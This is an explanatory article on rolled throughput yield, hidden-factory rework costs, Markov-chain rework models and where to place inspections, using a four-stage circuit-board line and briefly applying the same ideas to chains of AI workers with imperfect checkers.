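# Rolled throughput yield and where to place inspections, in factories and in chains of AI workers

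## The basic ideas of yield, rework and inspection

Suppose a factory line assembles circuit boards in four stages, which get 98%, 95%, 90% and 97% of their boards right, in that order. The probability that a board passes every stage right the first time is called the *rolled throughput yield*. If failures at different stages are independent, it is the product of the four rates, or about 81%. Quality engineers have methods for measuring this yield, for counting the cost of the repairs behind it, and for deciding whether and where to inspect boards along the line. All the sections on factories use this example.

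| Stage | Work | First-pass yield | A typical defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Print solder paste onto the bare board | 98% | Smeared paste |
| 2 | Place the components | 95% | A chip one row off its pads |
| 3 | Melt the solder in an oven | 90% | A joint that never fused |
| 4 | Fit the board into its case | 97% | A loose connector |

### The vocabulary

A *stage* is one step of a process, which takes in a unit of work and passes it on. Stage 3, for example, takes in a board with loose components and solders them in place. A *defect* is any way in which the unit departs from its specification, such as the joint that never fused. The *first-pass yield* of a stage is the share of units it gets right the first time, with no rework or scrap. At stage 3, that is 900 of every 1,000 boards.

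The factory can rework or scrap the other 100 boards. *Rework* means repeating or repairing work on a unit that failed, as when a technician melts a bad solder joint again. *Scrap* means discarding the unit with all the work already in it, so a board scorched in the oven is thrown away with its paste and components. *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning* (Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2018) reserves "rework" for sending a unit back to an earlier stage, uses "repair" for fixing it and letting it go on at a lower grade, and lists replacement with a good unit as a separate option. Here, "rework" covers the first two.

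*Final yield* is the number of good units produced, including reworked ones, divided by the number started. Suppose 1,000 boards enter the line and about 813 come through without a defect. If technicians repair 167 of the other 187 and scrap 20, the final yield is 98%. The *hidden factory* is the capacity spent on rework that final yield does not show, which here is the benches, people and hours used to repair the 167 boards.

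Companies do not all use these names in the same way. In *Yield the Right Way* (2000), the Six Sigma consultant Thomas Pyzdek defines "first-time yield" as the share of units at a particular inspection that pass it. By that definition, a stage can still score well if its boards are repaired before the inspector sees them. His stricter measure, "throughput yield", is the probability that nothing goes wrong with a unit at a given step. Anyone comparing the yields of two factories should first check whether either counts repaired units as passes.

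An *inspection* is an examination of a unit that leads to a decision to pass, rework or scrap it. Photographing every board after stage 3 is an inspection if the camera diverts suspect boards, but not if nobody acts on the pictures. The *checker* is the person, instrument or program that performs the examination. Its *miss rate* is the probability that it passes a defective unit. If the camera passes 10 of the 100 badly soldered boards, its miss rate is 10%. Its *false-reject rate* is the probability that it rejects a good unit. If the camera diverts 18 of the 900 sound boards, its false-reject rate is 2%. An *escape* is a defect that passes a check and moves on, such as the bad joint on each of the 10 boards that continue to stage 4. Even with this fairly good camera, one in six of the 108 boards sent to the technicians is sound.

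Statisticians call a false reject a type I error and a miss a type II error. Much of inspection theory assumes that neither occurs. *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies in discrete-part manufacturing* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006) classifies 32 of 58 papers on inspection as treating the inspector as perfect, and only 19 as allowing for both kinds of error. Rezaei-Malek and colleagues call the error-free assumption unrealistic. It matters a great deal when the checker is less dependable than a gauge.

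### Three decisions and one tension

The engineer in charge of the line has three questions to answer. The first is how much the line is losing, counting repairs as well as scrap. The second is whether a given inspection would save more than it costs, which it does when the defect rate is above the inspection's *break-even defect rate*. The third is where on the line to put the inspection, which involves a trade-off between two kinds of saving.

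Assume for now that the inspector is perfect and the factory scraps every bad board it finds. With a single inspection at the end of the line, the inspector examines 1,000 boards. By then, the 20 boards that went wrong at stage 1 have gone through three more stages, the 49 that went wrong at stage 2 have gone through two more, and the 93 that went wrong at stage 3 have gone through one more. The line has therefore performed 251 operations on boards that were already bad. Inspecting after every stage saves all 251 but takes about 3,750 examinations instead of 1,000, or roughly eleven extra examinations for each operation saved. The extra inspections save money if an operation costs fifty times as much as a camera check, but waste it if an examination costs about as much as an operation.

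Rework complicates the count of inspections. Rezaei-Malek and colleagues note that if a fault from the first stage is found only at the end, the factory may have to repeat every stage. Mandroli and colleagues add that inspecting close to the source helps engineers find the cause of a defect, while inspecting the finished product often reveals little about it. A count of inspections leaves out this benefit. Both are reasons to inspect early, but neither shows that inspecting at every stage is worth the cost.

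Many compromises lie between the two extremes. An engineer who can choose whether to inspect after each of four stages has 16 possible plans, and ten stages give 1,024. The engineer must also set the threshold between good and bad, choose whether to examine every unit or a sample, decide what to do when a result is unclear (usually take a second look), and choose between rework and scrap for the units that fail.

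### Where the ideas came from

Operations researchers began studying where to place inspections in the 1960s. Lindsay and Bishop's *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964) looked for the amount and location of inspection that would minimize the total cost of inspection and scrap. It showed that the cheapest plan always lies in a fairly small subset of the possible plans, and searched that subset with dynamic programming, which solves a large problem as a series of smaller ones. Dozens of papers followed, and 49 of the 58 classified by Mandroli and colleagues deal with a simple serial line like the one above. Meanwhile, the statistician W. Edwards Deming objected to relying on inspection at all. The third of his fourteen points for management, as the Deming Institute gives them, tells managers to stop depending on inspection for quality and to build quality into the product in the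 first place. Hunter's *Inspection is too late* quotes Deming's argument, which Deming credited to Harold Dodge, that a product's quality is already in it by the time anyone inspects it. The one use Hunter sees for inspection is gathering data on whether the process has gone out of control or whether an attempted improvement has worked. The placement researchers do not really dispute Deming's point. Mandroli and colleagues concede that an inspection strategy can improve what reaches the customer without improving the process that makes the defects. The two sides disagree about what to do while a process still gets one board in ten wrong.

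Bill Smith, a reliability engineer at the electronics company Motorola, noticed that systems failed much more often than the final product test predicted, according to the statistician John Ramberg in Quality Digest (2000). Smith attributed part of the gap to complexity, because a product with more parts has more chances to go wrong, and concluded that the company needed far better quality inside the process. *Dr. Harry's contributions to Six Sigma*, a timeline on the website of Smith's colleague Mikel Harry, dates Smith's study to 1984, the name "Six Sigma" to 1985 and the company-wide goal to 1987. The name refers to a process so consistent that the nearest specification limit lies six standard deviations from its average. In 1988 Motorola won the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, whose winners must explain their methods publicly. By the mid-1990s the programme had reached AlliedSignal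 and General Electric.

First-pass yield was in use before Six Sigma, which usually gets the credit for spreading the yield measures. A writer in Quality Magazine, looking back on the years before Motorola's first quality drive in 1981, remembers yields in the 40% range at home and of 80% to 90% among competitors, whose chips cost half as much. The company's headline figure was a defect rate. Another Quality Digest article recounts how Motorola's managers struggled in the early 1980s with how to measure a tenfold improvement. In stage 1 of the circuit-board line, for example, a yield of 98% cannot rise tenfold, but a defect rate of 2% can fall to 0.2%. Pyzdek, in *Motorola's Six Sigma Program* (1997), counts the move from percentages to parts per million among the company's most significant contributions. Rolled throughput yield spread mainly through Six Sigma training, where it is still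 a standard topic. A column on the trade site iSixSigma recommends it for teaching but warns that many companies soon drop it because it is impractical for a fairly complex process.

Most accounts credit the phrase "hidden factory" to Armand Feigenbaum, who wrote *Total Quality Control*, and he claimed it himself. In a 1994 IndustryWeek interview, *Dr. Armand Feigenbaum on the Cost of Quality and the Hidden Factory*, he spoke of "what I call the hidden organization or hidden factory" and estimated that it took up about 20% to 40% of the total capacity of many American companies. Walsh's *How to find and fix hidden factories* traces the phrase to a General Electric plant in the early 1960s, where Feigenbaum supposedly found that 30% of the activity was unplanned and served no customer. That date is less certain than the attribution, because it comes from a lecturer at the MIT Sloan School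 of Management telling the story decades later. Miller and Vollmann used the phrase as the title of a 1985 *Harvard Business Review* article, but with a different meaning. According to a summary by the accounting professor James Martin, their article was about support work, such as ordering and expediting, whose real causes are hidden in ordinary cost accounts.

Feigenbaum used the term broadly, for the part of an organisation "that exists to do bad work". Six Sigma teaching narrowed it. *Six Sigma Measurements* (2012), a set of course slides from Florida International University, applies the term to rework within an operation, which is the sense that fits the arithmetic of yields. Because the meanings differ, Feigenbaum's 20% to 40% is not an estimate of rework alone.

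### From boards to chains of AI workers

An *AI chain* is a sequence of AI model calls or agents in which each works from the output of the one before. An *agent* is a model that can take actions, such as running a program, to complete a task. In a software company's chain, for example, one AI worker might turn a customer's request into a specification, a second write the code, a third write the tests and a fourth write the manual. A *handoff* is the point where one worker's output becomes the next worker's input, as when the specification reaches the worker that writes the code. A *token* is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. Providers commonly charge by the token, so a chain's token count is roughly equivalent to labour hours and materials in a factory's accounts.

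People compare chains of AI workers with production lines because the two have the same structure. Rezaei-Malek and colleagues describe a multi-stage factory as a system in which the output of each stage is the input of the next, and almost the same definition fits an AI chain. The factory terms also carry over. An inspection becomes a *check*, which a person, a program or a second model may perform. Rework means asking a worker to try again, and *rollback* means discarding rejected work and restarting from the last accepted point. Mandroli and colleagues point out that inspection models represent an inspector by error rates and the number of repeated looks, whether the inspector is a person or a device. The same equations therefore apply to an AI checker with a known miss rate and a known false-reject rate.

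The comparison with a factory is weak where an error at one stage causes errors at later stages. Smeared paste at stage 1 spoils a board, but it does not make anyone at stage 4 more likely to leave a connector loose. In an AI chain, if the specification contains a wrong requirement, the next worker may write code that meets it, and tests written from the same specification will then pass. One mistake has spoiled the specification, the code and the tests that should have caught it. Multiplying the yields of separate stages does not account for this dependence, so an engineer who applies factory methods to an AI chain has to measure how far its errors depend on one another.

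## Calculating the yield of a whole line

The rolled throughput yield of the circuit-board line is the product of the first-pass yields of its four stages. To find a stage's first-pass yield, an engineer counts the boards that enter it, subtracts those that need rework or are scrapped there, and divides the remainder by the number that entered. The table shows the results for 1,000 boards, assuming that the factory scraps about a tenth of the boards that fail, repairs the rest on the spot and sends them on to the next stage.

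| Stage | Boards in | Reworked | Scrapped | Untouched | First-pass yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Print paste | 1,000 | 18 | 2 | 980 | 98.0% |
| 2. Place components | 998 | 45 | 5 | 948 | 95.0% |
| 3. Melt solder | 993 | 89 | 10 | 894 | 90.0% |
| 4. Fit case | 983 | 26 | 3 | 954 | 97.0% |

The product, 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97, is 0.813, or 81.3%.

ISSSP, a society of Six Sigma professionals, calculates a stage's yield as (in − rework − scrap) / in and extends the procedure to lines where several machines share one job. In its example, 300 units enter the line, three parallel operations divide the work in the middle, and 275 units finish. Each unit goes through only one of the three operations, so the calculation averages their yields of 87.3%, 88.7% and 90.5%, weighted by the share of units each handles. Multiplying them would assume that every unit went through all three. The weighted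 average is 88.7%, and multiplying it by the yields of the other operations gives a rolled throughput yield of 70.4%, compared with a final yield of 92%.

When a unit fails again after a repair, the yield calculation can either count the repeat failure or ignore it. ISSSP subtracts every failed pass, which lowers the yield of one stage in its example from 85% to 80%. The lower figure tracks the repair workload more closely, but it is no longer the probability of getting a unit right the first time, because a second failure doesn't affect that probability.

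### How rework drops out of the sum

The usual mistake is to divide the boards a stage passes on by the boards it takes in. Stage 1 takes in 1,000 boards and passes on 998, 18 of them repaired, so it seems to have a yield of 99.8%. Doing the same at every stage gives

998/1,000 × 993/998 × 983/993 × 980/983 = 980/1,000.

Each numerator cancels with the next denominator, leaving only the final yield of 98%, which counts none of the 178 repairs. ISSSP finds the same pattern in a video tutorial's example, where 95/100 × 85/95 × 80/85 reduces to 80/100.

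Cancelling the ratios still gives the right answer if the engineer follows only the boards that have never needed repair. With 1,000 boards at the start, then 980, 931, 838 and 813, the ratios cancel to 813/1,000. The error comes from putting repaired boards back into the count. For this reason, it is easy to misread the example in *What are throughput yield (YTP) and rolled throughput yield (YRT)?*, a help page from the statistics software company Minitab. It starts with 1,000 labels, of which 950 survive printing, 800 survive laminating and 700 survive cutting, which gives 70%. That is correct because the page counts only labels that needed no rework, and the failed ones never return. A reader who uses the same layout for a line that does return them will calculate final yield but call it rolled throughput yield.

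In a dialogue published by the Pyzdek Institute, a manager cannot understand why ten steps with yields of about 90% produce so little good output. His colleague calculates 0.9 to the tenth power, which is about 35%. The terms can add to the confusion. The colleague says people sometimes call final yield "rolled throughput yield", but the glossary below the dialogue defines the two differently.

### From defects to yield

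Many factories log how many defects they found (bad joints in a week, say) and how many boards they examined, but not how many boards were clean at each stage. Dividing the defects by the boards examined gives the *defects per unit*, or DPU, which a formula converts into an estimate of yield.

Suppose a board has 400 solder joints, each with a 1 in 4,000 chance of failing, independently of the others. The probability that all 400 are good is (1 − 1/4,000)^400, or 90.5%. When there are many opportunities for a defect and each is unlikely, this expression is very close to e^(−DPU), where e is about 2.718 and DPU, the average number of defects per unit, is 400 × 1/4,000 = 0.10. e^(−DPU) is the probability of zero events under the *Poisson distribution*, which describes how many rare, independent events occur. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for products assembled from several small chips, calculates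 part of its assembly yield the same way, from the yield of a single bond and the number of pins to bond. At 99.999% per bond, 10,000 pins would have a yield of 90.5%.

The yield of a whole line is the product of its stages' yields, and it can also be estimated from the sum of their defects per unit. If the four stages produce 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.03 defects per board, the total is 0.20 and the estimated yield of the line is exp(−0.20), or 81.9%. In Mikel Harry's three-step example on iSixSigma, the steps have 0.10, 0.05 and 0.008 defects per unit, and multiplying the yields gives 85.4%, the same as using the total of 0.158. Defects per unit can be added even if the stages examined different units. In a ten-operation example from Florida International University, one operation has 35 defects in 234 units and another has 72 in 1,202. The ten ratios add up to 0.739 defects per unit, which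 gives a rolled throughput yield of 47.8%.

Addition also makes it easy to predict how much an improvement will raise the yield. In *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, his course notes on chip manufacturing, Leachman (2014) points out that a cut in defects at one step multiplies the overall yield by a factor that depends only on the size of the cut. Halving the soldering defects from 0.10 to 0.05 per board multiplies the yield of the circuit-board line by exp(0.05), raising it from 81.9% to 86.1%. This relative gain of about 5% would be the same if the other three stages were much worse.

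The 81.9% is slightly higher than the 81.3% from counting boards. At stage 3, 100 boards in 1,000 fail. If each has exactly one defect, the DPU is 0.10 and the true yield is 90%. A Poisson distribution with the same DPU would put two or more defects on about five boards and leave more boards with none, so the formula gives 90.5%. *Rolled Throughput Yield*, a page of Six Sigma training material, compares the two methods on worked examples and also finds that the formula's estimates are too high, but that the difference shrinks as the defect rate falls.

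A larger error comes from confusing defects with defective units. An exchange on the blog of Gemba Academy, a training company, uses the example of eight defects on six units. That is 1.33 defects per unit, which converts to a yield of 26.4%. The 1.33 can't be the share of units that failed, because that share can't exceed 100%. The blog's author prefers multiplying the stage yields whenever a factory has them, with good reason. A board with five bad joints is still one failed board, so counting failed boards gives the correct yield for a stage however the defects cluster within it.

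### Normalised yield and working backwards

*Normalised yield* is the yield each stage would need, if all were equal, to give the line its actual rolled throughput yield. It is the geometric mean of the stage yields. For the circuit-board line, it is the fourth root of 0.813, or 94.9%. Managers use it to compare lines of different lengths, since a ten-stage line usually has a lower rolled throughput yield than a four-stage line with the same workmanship. The Pyzdek Institute cautions that it can mislead when the stage yields differ widely. Three perfect stages followed by one at 81.3% would also have a normalised yield of 94.9%, although only one stage needs fixing.

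The same root, taken of a target, shows what the target demands of each stage.

| Stages | Line yield if each stage is 99% | Stage yield needed for a 90% line |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% | 97.40% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.95% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 99.895% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.989% |

If 100 stages share the defect allowance equally, each can spoil only about one unit in 950. A planner can also divide the total allowance of roughly 0.105 defects per unit unequally, for example by giving half to a difficult stage and splitting the rest among the other 99.

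### When failures are not independent

The product rule always holds for conditional chances. The chance of a clean board is the chance of passing stage 1, times the chance that a board clean so far passes stage 2, and so on. If the stages are independent, an engineer can replace those conditional chances with the ordinary first-pass yields, measured on all the boards that enter each stage. Florida International University lists independence among the assumptions of Six Sigma, and ISSSP explains it as defects in one operation not influencing defects in another. That explanation is a little too narrow, because two stages can fail together without either influencing the other. For example, a warped bare board may take paste badly, hold its components badly and solder badly.

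For the circuit-board line, the assumption cannot cause much error. In a batch of 1,000 boards, 20, 50, 100 and 30 fail at the four stages. At worst, no board fails twice, so the failures fall on 200 different boards and 80% pass every stage without a failure. At best, every failure falls on one of the 100 boards that fail at stage 3, and 90% pass every stage without a failure. The true figure therefore lies between 80% and 90%, whatever the correlation. The table shows how the 1,000 boards would divide if technicians repaired every failure and all the boards finished.

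| Failures per board | No board fails twice | Independent stages | Greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 813 | 900 |
| One | 200 | 175 | 50 |
| Two | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| Three or four | 0 | Fewer than 1 | 30 |
| Variance of the count | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

In general, the lower limit is 100% minus the sum of the stages' failure rates, or zero if that is negative, and the upper limit is the yield of the worst stage. On a long or poor line, the range can be too wide to be useful. Another example from Florida International University has ten stages with yields between 82% and 95%. Their product is 27%, but the failure rates add up to more than 100%, so the stage yields establish only that the line's true yield is between 0% and 82%.

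The product of the step yields is more likely to be too low than too high. Shared causes, such as a warped board or a bad batch of paste, concentrate failures on the same units, so more of the other units have none. The product is too high when failing one step makes a unit less likely to fail another, which requires something like a technician who also straightens a chip while fixing a paste fault. The best evidence of clustering comes from chip manufacturing, where Leachman reports that defect densities vary widely between chips, wafers and production lots. The Poisson formula therefore tends to underestimate the yield of large chips and of chips that average more than one defect.

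The formula can be far off, as two example production lines in the Pyzdek Institute's dialogue show. Each line makes ten units with ten critical characteristics per unit, and each has five defects, or 0.5 per unit, so the formula gives a yield of 61% for both. On the first line, the defects fall on five different units, which leaves 50% of the units defect-free. On the second, all five defects fall on one unit, so 90% are defect-free.

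Chipmakers allow for clustering with the *negative binomial* model, in which the yield is (1 + DPU/α)^(−α). The cluster parameter α is small when defects bunch together and large when they scatter. At 0.20 defects per board, the yield is 87.1% if α is 0.2 and 83.3% if α is 1, and it approaches the Poisson figure of 81.9% as α grows. Leachman estimates α from the defect counts of individual chips, as mean²/(variance − mean). In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so a variance well above the mean suggests clustering. He treats the two models as practically the same once α reaches about 10, while *Multilevel Clustering Fault Model for IC Manufacture* describes clustering as disappearing above 4 or 5. At the circuit-board line's defect rates, the calculated yield differs by about a fifth of a percentage point between these two thresholds.

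Stage totals don't show any of this. To detect clustering across stages, the factory has to give each board a serial number and record its result at every stage. If stage 2 fails 50 boards in 1,000 and stage 3 fails 100, about five boards should fail at both if the failures are independent. Finding 25 would suggest a common cause. To detect clustering in time, the factory can look at consecutive pairs of boards. If failures are unrelated, both boards should be clean in about 66% of pairs, and a clearly higher share suggests that the line has good and bad spells. An engineer with these records doesn't need to multiply the stage yields, because the share of boards with a clean history is the rolled throughput yield.

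Serial numbers cannot help forecast the yield of a product that nobody has made yet. Holden (2019), in *Calculating your PCB Complexity & First Pass Yields*, warns that specifications which are harmless one at a time can together cut a circuit board's yield dramatically. He forecasts yield from an index of the design's complexity, using a curve fitted to boards already in production. Another exception is a product with built-in spare parts, which may still work after a component fails. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) multiplies the yields of wafer, die, packaging and test for a conventional chip, but rejects simple multiplication for systems of several chips because their manufacturing flow is more complex. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) accounts for spare modules and connections by simulating random faults and checking whether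 the remaining parts still form a working network.

### Better scores without better boards

Managers can reach a yield target by changing what they count. Harry, on iSixSigma, calls one version of this "denominator management". His example is a resistor with two soldered leads, one of which fails a pull test. That is one defect in two opportunities, or 0.5 defects per opportunity. A manager who also counts the top and bottom joints and the holes can claim eight opportunities and report 0.125, an apparent fourfold improvement on the same resistor. This doesn't affect defects per unit or rolled throughput yield, because neither depends on the number of opportunities. Another iSixSigma column advises counting opportunities only when comparing dissimilar products or services.

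Redrawing the stage boundaries can raise the measured yield. If the factory splits each of its four stages into two on paper, the rolled throughput yield stays at 81.3%, but the normalised yield rises from 94.9% to 97.4%. Counting a repair bench as part of the stage before it has a larger effect. If stage 3 officially includes a touch-up station that fixes nine out of ten bad joints before anyone records a failure, its yield becomes 99%, and the line's rolled throughput yield appears to rise to 89.4%. This can happen without any intent to deceive. WATS, a vendor of software for test data, describes factories that register a failure only when a unit goes to repair, and so miss everything that happened at the test station before then.

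Very high yields are also hard to establish from small samples. If 100 boards go through a stage without a failure, the estimated yield is 100%, but a defect rate of up to 3% is consistent with that result at 95% confidence. At a 3% defect rate, 100 good boards in a row would happen about 5% of the time. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2023) covers samples like this, which contain no defects. To show with the same confidence that a stage reaches the 99.895% yield needed on a 100-stage line, the factory would need about 2,850 boards in a row without a failure. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, argue for setting the margin of error relative to the size of the proportion, because an uncertainty of half a percentage point is tolerable for a stage that fails 10% of its boards but useless for one that fails 0.1%.

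Reporting more digits does not help. In *The Parts-Per-Million Problem*, Wheeler (2015) recalls a factory where every department displayed its monthly defect rate in parts per million and none was below 30,000. A department with 368 bad parts out of 7,555 would report 48,709 parts per million, or 4.9%. Because of sampling error alone, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 44,000 to 54,000.

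Counting uninspected boards as good inflates the yield. If an inspector examines the paste on 200 of the 1,000 boards and finds four smeared, the yield is 196 out of 200, or 98%. Subtracting the four defects from all 1,000 boards would give 99.6%. Under Harry's rule on iSixSigma, a defect opportunity becomes "active" only after someone has assessed it, so the calculation excludes the other 800 boards.

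The same problem arises when a test covers every board but not every possible fault. *On Defect Level Estimation and the Clustering Effect* (de Sousa, 2000) reviews the formulas chipmakers use for this. The simplest formula assumes that faults are independent. It gives the measured yield as the true yield raised to the power of the fraction of possible faults that the test covers. If the final test on the circuit-board line covers three quarters of the possible faults, the measured yield is 85.6% when the true yield is 81.3%, and one in twenty of the boards that pass is defective. Fewer defective boards pass if faults tend to occur together, because the test has several chances to catch a board with several faults.

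Even an accurate yield gives every defect the same weight. The Pyzdek Institute argues that rolled throughput yield tracks rework costs better than a count of good units does, but its example assumes that every defect costs $100 to fix. On the circuit-board line, eliminating smeared paste would raise the rolled throughput yield from 81.3% to 82.9%, and cutting loose connectors from 3% to 1% would raise it to 83.0%. The two projects look equally good, but a technician can wipe off smeared paste and reprint the board in a minute, while a loose connector may go unnoticed until the product reaches a customer.

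## Counting the cost of rework

Suppose each stage of the circuit-board line reworks its failed boards once, 80% of them then pass, and the factory scraps the rest. Stage 3 gets 90% of its boards right the first time and recovers another 8%, so 98% go on to stage 4. Stages 1, 2 and 4 pass on 99.6%, 99% and 99.4%. Multiplying the four figures gives a final yield of 96.1%. The rolled throughput yield stays at 81.3%, because repairs do not affect it. The gap of 14.8 percentage points is the share of boards that reach the end of the line only because someone repaired them, and the work of repairing them is the hidden factory.

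The gap understates that work. For every 1,000 boards started, technicians make about 197 repair attempts, but only 148 finished boards have been repaired. The other attempts are second repairs at later stages and repairs to boards that the factory ends up scrapping. If reprinting paste costs $1, repositioning a chip $3, resoldering a joint $6 and refitting a case $4, the repairs cost about $877 per 1,000 boards, and stage 3 accounts for two thirds of that.

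A planner who overlooks the hidden factory will overestimate how much the line can make. Hajji, Dhouib and Gharbi (2026), in *Performance of Production Cells with Scrap and Reworks*, modelled a machine that makes, inspects and reworks its own parts. In their base case, each inspection sends 11% of parts for rework and 5% to scrap, and a part can be reworked up to three times. The final yield is 94.4%, but only 84.0% of the machine's working cycles produce a good part. The ratio of these figures, 1.12, is the average number of attempts per part. With 20% rework, planners who treat the final yield as the machine's quality rate can overestimate its output by up to 25%.

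### Repeating a stage until the board passes

The simplest kind of rework repeats a stage until the board passes. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and let E be the average number of attempts. Every board needs one attempt. With probability 1 − p that attempt fails, which puts the board back where it started, needing another E attempts on average. So

E = 1 + (1 − p) × E, which gives E = 1/p.

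Stage 3 takes 1/0.90, or about 1.11, attempts per board on average. *Simulation-Based Analytics for Fabrication Quality-Associated Decision Support* (2019) uses the same result for prefabricated building components, taking the failure rate from past inspection records.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whether a technician or an AI model repeats the task. If repairs succeed with a different probability r, the average number of attempts becomes 1 + (1 − p)/r. At stage 3, repairs that work half the time would raise the average from 1.11 to 1.20. Limiting each board to one rework would give an average of 1.10 attempts, but some boards would still be bad at the end.

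### Sending boards back to an earlier stage

Technicians cannot always fix a board at the stage where it failed. If a chip slides off its pads in the oven, a technician may have to remove it and send the board back to stage 2. The number of visits to one stage then depends on failures at another. Engineers calculate this number with a *Markov chain*, a model in which a unit moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state.

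The states of a production line are its stages plus the ways a unit can leave the line. *Applications of Finite Markov Chain Models to Management* (2016) calls a state *absorbing* if a unit that enters it can never leave, and calls the chain absorbing if a unit can eventually reach such a state from any starting state. "Finished" and "scrapped" are both absorbing states.

Suppose stage 2 repeats its own failures (5%), stage 3 sends its failures (10%) back to stage 2, and the factory scraps nothing. Let v₂ and v₃ be the average number of visits a board makes to each stage. A board comes to stage 2 once from stage 1, again after every failure at stage 2, and again after every failure at stage 3. It comes to stage 3 after every success at stage 2. So

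v₂ = 1 + 0.05v₂ + 0.10v₃
v₃ = 0.95v₂

The solution is 1.17 visits per board to stage 2 and 1.11 to stage 3. If stage 3 could fix its own failures, stage 2 would need only 1.05 visits per board. Sending stage 3's failures back to stage 2 therefore adds about 117 placements per 1,000 boards, without changing either stage's first-pass yield.

For a longer line, it is easier to solve the equations by computer in matrix form. The engineer puts the probabilities of moving between non-absorbing states in a matrix, Q. For stages 2 and 3, its rows are (0.05, 0.95) and (0.10, 0). Q² gives the chance of being in each state after two moves, Q³ gives the chance after three, and so on. Adding all these chances, including the starting position, gives the average number of visits to each state. This sum, I + Q + Q² + …, equals (I − Q)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, and is called the *fundamental matrix*.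 Its rows here are (1.17, 1.11) and (0.12, 1.11). The first row gives the average visits to stages 2 and 3 for a board starting at stage 2. The second is for a board already at stage 3, which will make another 0.12 visits to stage 2 on average.

The route that failed boards take can matter as much as how many fail. The next table assumes that every board eventually passes and that a repeated operation is as likely to succeed as the original.

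| What happens to failed boards | Stage operations per finished board |
|---|---|
| Each stage repeats its own failures | 4.22 |
| Stage 3 failures return to stage 2; other stages repeat theirs | 4.33 |
| Inspectors find failures only at the end, and the board repeats all four stages | 4.92 |

A board that never failed would need four operations. Restarting from the beginning after each failure therefore adds about four times as much work as fixing the failure on the spot.

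Parts can also leave the chain as scrap. Dennis Bricker, an industrial engineer at the University of Iowa, works through an example with three machines and an inspection after each. The inspector can pass a part, return it to the machine it just left, or scrap it. The machines also ruin some parts outright. Only 61.7% of the blanks that enter become finished parts, so each finished part uses 1.62 blanks and costs about $342, after subtracting the value of the scrap. If the inspectors scrapped the parts they now return, only 51.6% would finish, and each finished part would use 1.94 blanks and cost about $375, so rework is worthwhile in this example.

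### What rework does to capacity

Reworked boards compete with new ones for the same machines. Suppose new boards alone would keep a stage busy 88% of the time. If 10% of all passes fail and have to be repeated, the load rises to 0.88/0.90, or 97.8%. In a simple single-server queue, the average number of jobs waiting or in process is

load / (1 − load).

The stage holds an average of about 7 jobs at 88% utilization and 44 at 97.8%. Dividing that number by the rate at which new jobs arrive gives the average time a job spends at the stage. If one pass takes five minutes, that time rises from about 42 minutes to more than four hours.

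These figures assume that jobs arrive at random at a steady average rate, that processing times vary widely (with an exponential distribution), and that there is one machine with unlimited waiting room. They also assume that rework takes as long as new work, that each pass fails independently, and that the stage has run long enough to reach a steady state. A real factory has more regular processing times and shorter queues. If every pass took exactly five minutes, the averages would be about 4 and 25 jobs, still a sixfold increase. The queue grows this much because spare capacity shrinks from 12% to 2.2%.

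To find hidden factories, Carrier, a systems-dynamics specialist interviewed by Walsh, looks for symptoms including long queues and missing time, such as late deliveries and jobs that planners keep rescheduling. These signs are useful where nobody logs the repairs.

Rework can also move the *bottleneck*, the stage that limits the output of the whole line. Course notes published on a blog by the software company SAP (2015) calculate each stage's load by dividing the number of passes it must make to meet demand by its capacity. The stage with the highest load is the bottleneck. Suppose the factory wants 100 finished boards an hour, and stage 2 can process 115 an hour and stage 3 can process 112. Without rework, stage 3 has the higher load, at 89% compared with 87% for stage 2. If stage 3 failures return to stage 2, the load rises to 99% at stage 3 and 102% at stage 2. Stage 2 is now the bottleneck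 and cannot keep up, although it is not the stage with the most failures.

One remedy is to work more slowly. *The Production of Service*, a theoretical study of systems with rework, points out that longer processing uses more capacity but also reduces rework, so it can raise or lower the workload. Suppose a slower oven setting raised stage 3's yield from 90% to 96%. The workload would fall as long as each pass took less than 6.7% longer, because 0.96/0.90 is about 1.067.

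When a machine takes time to switch between new work and rework, another remedy is to let the rework accumulate. *Optimal Operating Policy for a Bottleneck with Random Rework* shows that the cheapest policy is to switch to rework after a batch of new jobs only if the number of jobs waiting for rework exceeds a threshold.

### Choosing between rework, repair, replacement and scrap

Some defects leave the factory no choice because they cannot be repaired. Mandroli and colleagues distinguish inspection models that specify in advance which defects are repairable from models in which a repair succeeds only with some probability. When the factory has a choice, it can compare the value of each option. The table shows these values for a board that fails at stage 3, assuming a sound board is worth $40 at that point and a scrapped one $4.

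| Option | Cost | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rework the joint once | $6 | 80% | $40 | $26.80 |
| Repair for sale at a lower grade | $2 | 95% | $25 | $21.95 |
| Scrap | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | $4.00 |
| Replace with a sound board from stock | $40 | 100% | $40, plus $4 for the scrapped board | $4.00 |

Replacement looks no better than scrap because the replacement board costs as much to make as it is worth. But it lets the order ship on time, which is worthwhile when a late delivery would be expensive, provided the factory has made a spare in advance. In Bricker's example, setting up the machines costs $10,000. The cheapest way to fill an order for 15 parts is to start 31 blanks, which yield 19 good parts on average, because a second setup would cost far more than a few surplus parts.

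Another rework attempt is worth making if it costs less than its chance of success times the difference in value between a good board and a scrapped one. If the attempt costs $6 and the difference is $36, the chance of success has to exceed 16.7%.

A limit on rework attempts makes sense only if later attempts are less likely to work, cost more or do more harm. Otherwise, a board worth reworking once would be worth reworking until it passed. Later attempts usually are less likely to work, because boards that can't be repaired make up a growing share of those left. Suppose that 84 of 100 failed boards have a bad joint that each attempt fixes 95% of the time, while the other 16 are warped beyond repair. The first attempt succeeds on about 80% of the boards, the second on about 20% of those left, and the third on about 1%. If the break-even chance of success is 16.7%, the factory should stop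 after two attempts.

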